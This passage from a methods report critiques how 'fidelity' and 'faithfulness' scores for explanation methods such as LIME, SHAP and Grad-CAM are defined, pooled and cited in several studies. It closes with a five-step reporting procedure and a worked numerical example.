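Published scores influence which explanation methods people use. For example, *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024) tested LIME and Grad-CAM but left out SHAP, partly because of early experiments and partly because other papers, including a comparison on remote-sensing images, had preferred the first two. Relying on another paper's ranking makes sense only if the scores behind it measure the same thing, which can be hard to check.

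### The pooled scores for medical imaging

*Beyond Post hoc Explanations* (Singh, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) combined 67 studies of AI in medical imaging and calculated an average fidelity for three explanation methods. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | LIME | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 studies | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.54 (0.51–0.57) | 0.38 (0.35–0.41) |
| Radiology (23) | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.55 (0.51–0.59) | 0.38 (0.34–0.42) |
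| Pathology (19) | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.52 (0.48–0.56) | 0.39 (0.35–0.43) |
| Ophthalmology (25) | 0.81 (0.77–0.85) | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) |

Singh and colleagues conclude that local approximation methods represent medical imaging models more faithfully than gradient-based methods do. According to their methods section, the 0.81 they report for LIME comes from a removal test. They record the model's confidence, mask the regions that an explanation marks as important, and compute the Pearson correlation between the importance scores and the changes in confidence. This correlation measures faithfulness, as this report uses the term, and can be computed without a surrogate. A reader could easily mistake it for the accuracy of LIME's surrogate.

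They credit this protocol to *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but that paper is about stability, meaning how much an explanation changes between neighbouring inputs. The protocol is much closer to a test in another paper by the same researchers, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), where faithfulness is the correlation between relevance scores and drops in the predicted probability.

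### Whether the 67 studies measured the same thing

The article doesn't show that the pooled studies followed this protocol. Singh and colleagues extracted published results, and a study could qualify by reporting fidelity, stability or a comparison of model performance. In their limitations section, they write that "limited standardization of fidelity measurement protocols" made results hard to compare and may have biased the analysis. The studies therefore probably didn't share a single definition of fidelity.

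The article also doesn't provide enough detail to work out which definition each study used. Its reference list has only 38 entries, too few to identify 67 studies. According to the data statement, the supplement contains the reporting checklist, the search strategies and a list of the excluded studies, but the extraction forms are available only on request. The results table also gives the same number of studies for all three methods, although a study could qualify by using just one of them.

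The results varied widely between studies. I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was above 75% for every comparison. The narrow confidence intervals describe only the averages. If all 67 studies contributed equally, an interval of ±0.03 implies a standard deviation of about 0.125 between studies. About 95% of the LIME scores would then lie between 0.56 and 1, and about 95% of the SHAP scores between 0.13 and 0.63. This estimate is rough because LIME's interval is as wide for all 67 studies as for the 19 pathology studies alone, and pooling more studies normally narrows the interval.

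Those two ranges barely overlap, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the gap between LIME and SHAP, but a systematic difference in what the studies measured could. LIME's software computes an R² for every explanation, so a study that reports "fidelity" for LIME may be reporting surrogate fidelity. Grad-CAM produces no such number, so a study of it has to use a different measure.

Mixing the two measures could have a large effect. In the survey by Bodria and colleagues, comparing LIME's surrogate fidelity of 0.96 on one model with SHAP's faithfulness of 0.44 would put LIME far ahead, although SHAP was the more faithful of the two. Without the extraction forms, we cannot tell whether the meta-analysis mixed scores in this way.

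Singh and colleagues also contradict their own table when they later write that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30–40% fidelity in medical imaging, which fits SHAP's 0.38 but not LIME's 0.81. They also state that current explanations misrepresent the model's reasoning in 55–68% of cases. A correlation can't be converted into a share of cases, since an average of 0.38 could come from mediocre explanations of every image or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. Even subtracting the three averages from 1 gives 19%, 46% and 62%, not a range of 55–68%.

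### How a later review used the figures

In April 2026, the same three averages appeared in a review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026). Borra and colleagues first explain that LIME approximates a model with a simpler surrogate near one input. They then write that LIME "has demonstrated strong local fidelity" and cite the averages, 0.81, 0.38 and 0.54, as meta-analytic evidence from radiology.

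The meta-analysis defines the 0.81 as a correlation from a masking test, but the passage places it directly after a description of LIME's surrogate, where it looks like a measure of how well the surrogate fits. The figures are also averages across all three specialties, but a reader would think that all the evidence came from radiology. The numerical error is tiny, since the radiology averages were 0.82, 0.38 and 0.55. The passage also leaves out the I² above 75%, the lack of standard protocols and the conflicting 30–40%.

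Borra and colleagues warn that LIME's results can change with how it divides the image and how many perturbations it uses, and they describe all three methods as exploratory tools. But someone looking for a method could take the 0.81 from the review without seeing any of the problems in the original article.

Other evidence gives little support for such precise averages. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) reviewed 371 studies and found that 193 had validated their explanations. It classified only 10 of these as relying on quantitative metrics, though another 74 combined several approaches, which may have included metrics. The review covers only cancer radiology, so it overlaps with just part of the meta-analysis.

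A different measure can also produce a different ranking. *Transparent brain tumor detection using DenseNet169 and LIME* (2025) compared explanations of 100 brain scans with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. It scored each explanation by dividing the area it shared with the outline by the total area the two covered. Grad-CAM scored 0.68, Integrated Gradients 0.63, LIME 0.61 and Deep SHAP 0.60. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to boxes drawn around objects applies here too, because the score measures whether the explanation marks the tumour, not whether the network used the tumour.

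### Dropping the method or reading the blank as zero

Researchers can avoid a blank cell by mixing different quantities in one column or by dropping every method that has no surrogate. Dropping them is reasonable if the researchers limit their question to surrogates from the start. But if they don't explain the omission, readers may assume that Integrated Gradients performed badly or that nobody considered it, and the winner may look like the best method overall.

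A blank can mislead more when software combines several scores. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* averages a robustness score and a fidelity score into a single "Trust Score". Suppose a similar comparison gave LIME 0.7 for robustness and 0.8 for surrogate fidelity, and Integrated Gradients 0.9 for robustness and a blank for fidelity. LIME's average is 0.75. The average for Integrated Gradients is 0.45 if the software counts the blank as zero and 0.9 if it skips the blank. The ranking would then depend on how the software handles the blank, not on the explanations.

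### Training a new surrogate on the top features

Researchers can also supply a missing score by training a surrogate themselves, as Safak, Uzun and colleagues (2026) did in *Hybrid Explainable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Sensor-Based Detection of Metritis-Causing Bacteria*. They used gas, temperature and humidity readings from the uteruses of 489 cows to build a separate detection model for each of seven kinds of bacteria. They explained the models with SHAP, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE). PDP plots the average prediction as one feature varies. ALE plots the summed effects of small changes in a feature, which reduces the need for unrealistic combinations of values.

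To compute fidelity, Safak and colleagues took each method's seven highest-ranked features out of nine. They trained a decision tree on those features to copy the model's labels and reported the share of held-out records on which the tree and the model agreed. They computed faithfulness separately, as the rank correlation between a method's scores and the accuracy lost when each feature's values were shuffled. The table shows results for two of the bacteria.

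| Bacterium | Method | Features left out | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coagulase-negative staphylococci | PDP | CO₂, NO₂ | 0.841 | 0.750 |
| Coagulase-negative staphylococci | ALE | CO₂, NO₂ | 0.841 | 0.321 |
| *Clostridium* | SHAP | humidity, T2620 gas sensor | 0.854 | 0.679 |
| *Clostridium* | PDP | humidity, T2620 gas sensor | 0.785 | 0.321 |
| *Clostridium* | ALE | humidity, T2620 gas sensor | 0.772 | 0.036 |

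The importance scores affect the tree only by determining which features it receives. For the staphylococci, PDP and ALE selected the same seven features and got the same fidelity, even though their faithfulness differed widely. The same can happen in the worked example f = x1 + x1·x2 if we add an unused third feature and keep the top two. The attributions (5, 3, 0), (3, 5, 0) and (−100, 108, 0) all select x1 and x2, so they produce the same tree and get the same fidelity.

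For *Clostridium*, the three methods also selected the same seven features but gave them different importance scores. NO₂ scored 0.069 with SHAP, 0.233 with PDP and 0.372 with ALE. Because the features were the same, the fidelity scores should have been identical, but they ranged from 0.772 to 0.854. The difference must come from another part of the procedure, such as how the data were split or how the tree was fitted.

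Keeping seven of nine features also makes the test easy. A random ranking would keep the most important feature 78% of the time and both of the two most important features 58% of the time. The published results include no random ranking, so we can't tell how much of the 0.854 reflects SHAP's choice of features.

Safak and colleagues used both scores to choose one explanation method for each bacterium, and they acknowledge that this may introduce selection bias. They chose SHAP for *Clostridium*, where it had higher faithfulness and higher fidelity, but only the faithfulness score supports that choice. The tree's score measures only whether the selected features are enough to reproduce the model's labels. A column heading such as "label agreement of a tree trained on the top seven features" would make this clear.

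Some surrogate scores don't depend on the explanation method. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define "surrogate fidelity" as how closely a decision tree with three levels reproduces the model's predictions. The tree is the same whether a researcher uses LIME or Integrated Gradients, so the score measures how well a simple tree can copy the model. Munoz and colleagues say they want to compare models, not explanation methods.

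### When "fidelity" measures removal

The fidelity score in *A Formal Methodological Framework* is a removal measure, as its pattern of values suggested. The method replaces the k highest-ranked features with their average values and computes

F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features replaced)| / (|f(x)| + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula gives a score near 1 when the prediction barely changes. But the paper interprets a score near 1 as a sign that removing the features noticeably changes the prediction, which is the opposite.

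In the worked example, the output is 8. Removing x1 lowers it to 0, so an explanation that names x1 as the most important feature scores 0. Removing x2 lowers the output to 2, so an explanation that names x2 scores 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. An explanation that names a third feature that the model ignores would score a perfect 1.

This affects the paper's conclusions about its neural network, which predicts malnutrition levels in Madagascar. LIME scores 0.984 after its top three features are removed, and the paper takes this as evidence that those features are "genuinely important". But according to the formula, removing them changed the prediction by only 1.6% on average, while removing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%.

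The error also affects the Trust Score, which is 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP on this network. If we replace each fidelity score F with 1 − F, so that a larger change in the prediction counts as better, the Trust Scores become about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which puts SHAP ahead. A random ranking of the features would have exposed the error, because it would probably have scored higher than a good ranking.

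Other papers use the terms the other way round. *Transfer learning with fuzzy decision support for multi-class lung disease classification* (2025) defines a "faithfulness score" as 1 minus the average gap between the model's output and the explanation's output. Qureshi and colleagues call essentially the same formula "score fidelity". Readers therefore need the formula to know what either word means in a given paper.

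### A reporting procedure

Five steps would prevent most of these errors.

1. Name the quantity. A column heading such as "R² of the fitted surrogate" or "faithfulness correlation" is much clearer than "fidelity". The report should also give the formula and state whether high or low values are better. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, does this for ROAD, where lower is better, and for faithfulness correlation, where higher is better. The name of the method should be just as specific, particularly for the versions of SHAP. Authors of a meta-analysis should record these details for every study and pool only scores of the same kind.

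2. State where the score applies. For a method without a surrogate, the cell for surrogate fidelity should contain "not applicable", and any combined score should exclude that column for every method. If researchers train an extra surrogate, it needs its own column that describes what they trained it on.

3. Mark scores that are perfect by construction. A 1.000 that follows from completeness, like TreeSHAP's, can confirm that the software works, but it shouldn't count towards a ranking.

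4. Judge all methods on the same stated neighbourhoods. The report should specify how the test changes the input, how it weights the samples, and whether each surrogate keeps its own intercept or has to pass through f(x). Setting features to zero and adding noise can favour different methods, so a general comparison should include both. If users will rely on the explanation to predict one particular kind of change, that kind should be the main test.

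5. Include a random or constant reference. For example, LIME's label agreement of 53.8% on the retinopathy data in the study by Qureshi and colleagues was at most 3.8 percentage points better than a constant answer, because always giving the more common of two labels would match at least 50%. For attributions, the reference can be a random ranking or an equal score for every feature.

The table applies these steps to the worked example at the input (2, 3). The first column of scores uses each surrogate's own intercept, and the next two make every linear function pass through f(x). The four on/off inputs count equally, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Higher scores are better, except for deletion. The equal split gives each feature half of the output.

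| Method and attribution | R² of the fitted surrogate, on/off inputs | R² through f(x), on/off inputs | R² through f(x), noise | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights (5, 3) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP (5, 3) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients (5, 3) | not applicable | 0.58 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input (8, 6) | not applicable | 0.16 | 0.9995 | 2 |
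| Reference | 0 (constant output) | 0.53 (equal split) | 0.78 (equal split) | 2.5 (random order) |

The three methods that give the attribution (5, 3) differ only in the first column. Gradient × Input does much better than the equal split under noise but much worse on the on/off inputs.

How good the 0.58 looks also depends on the reference. On the on/off inputs, the equal split has a total squared error of 20, and the Integrated Gradients attribution (5, 3) reduces it by only a tenth, to 18.
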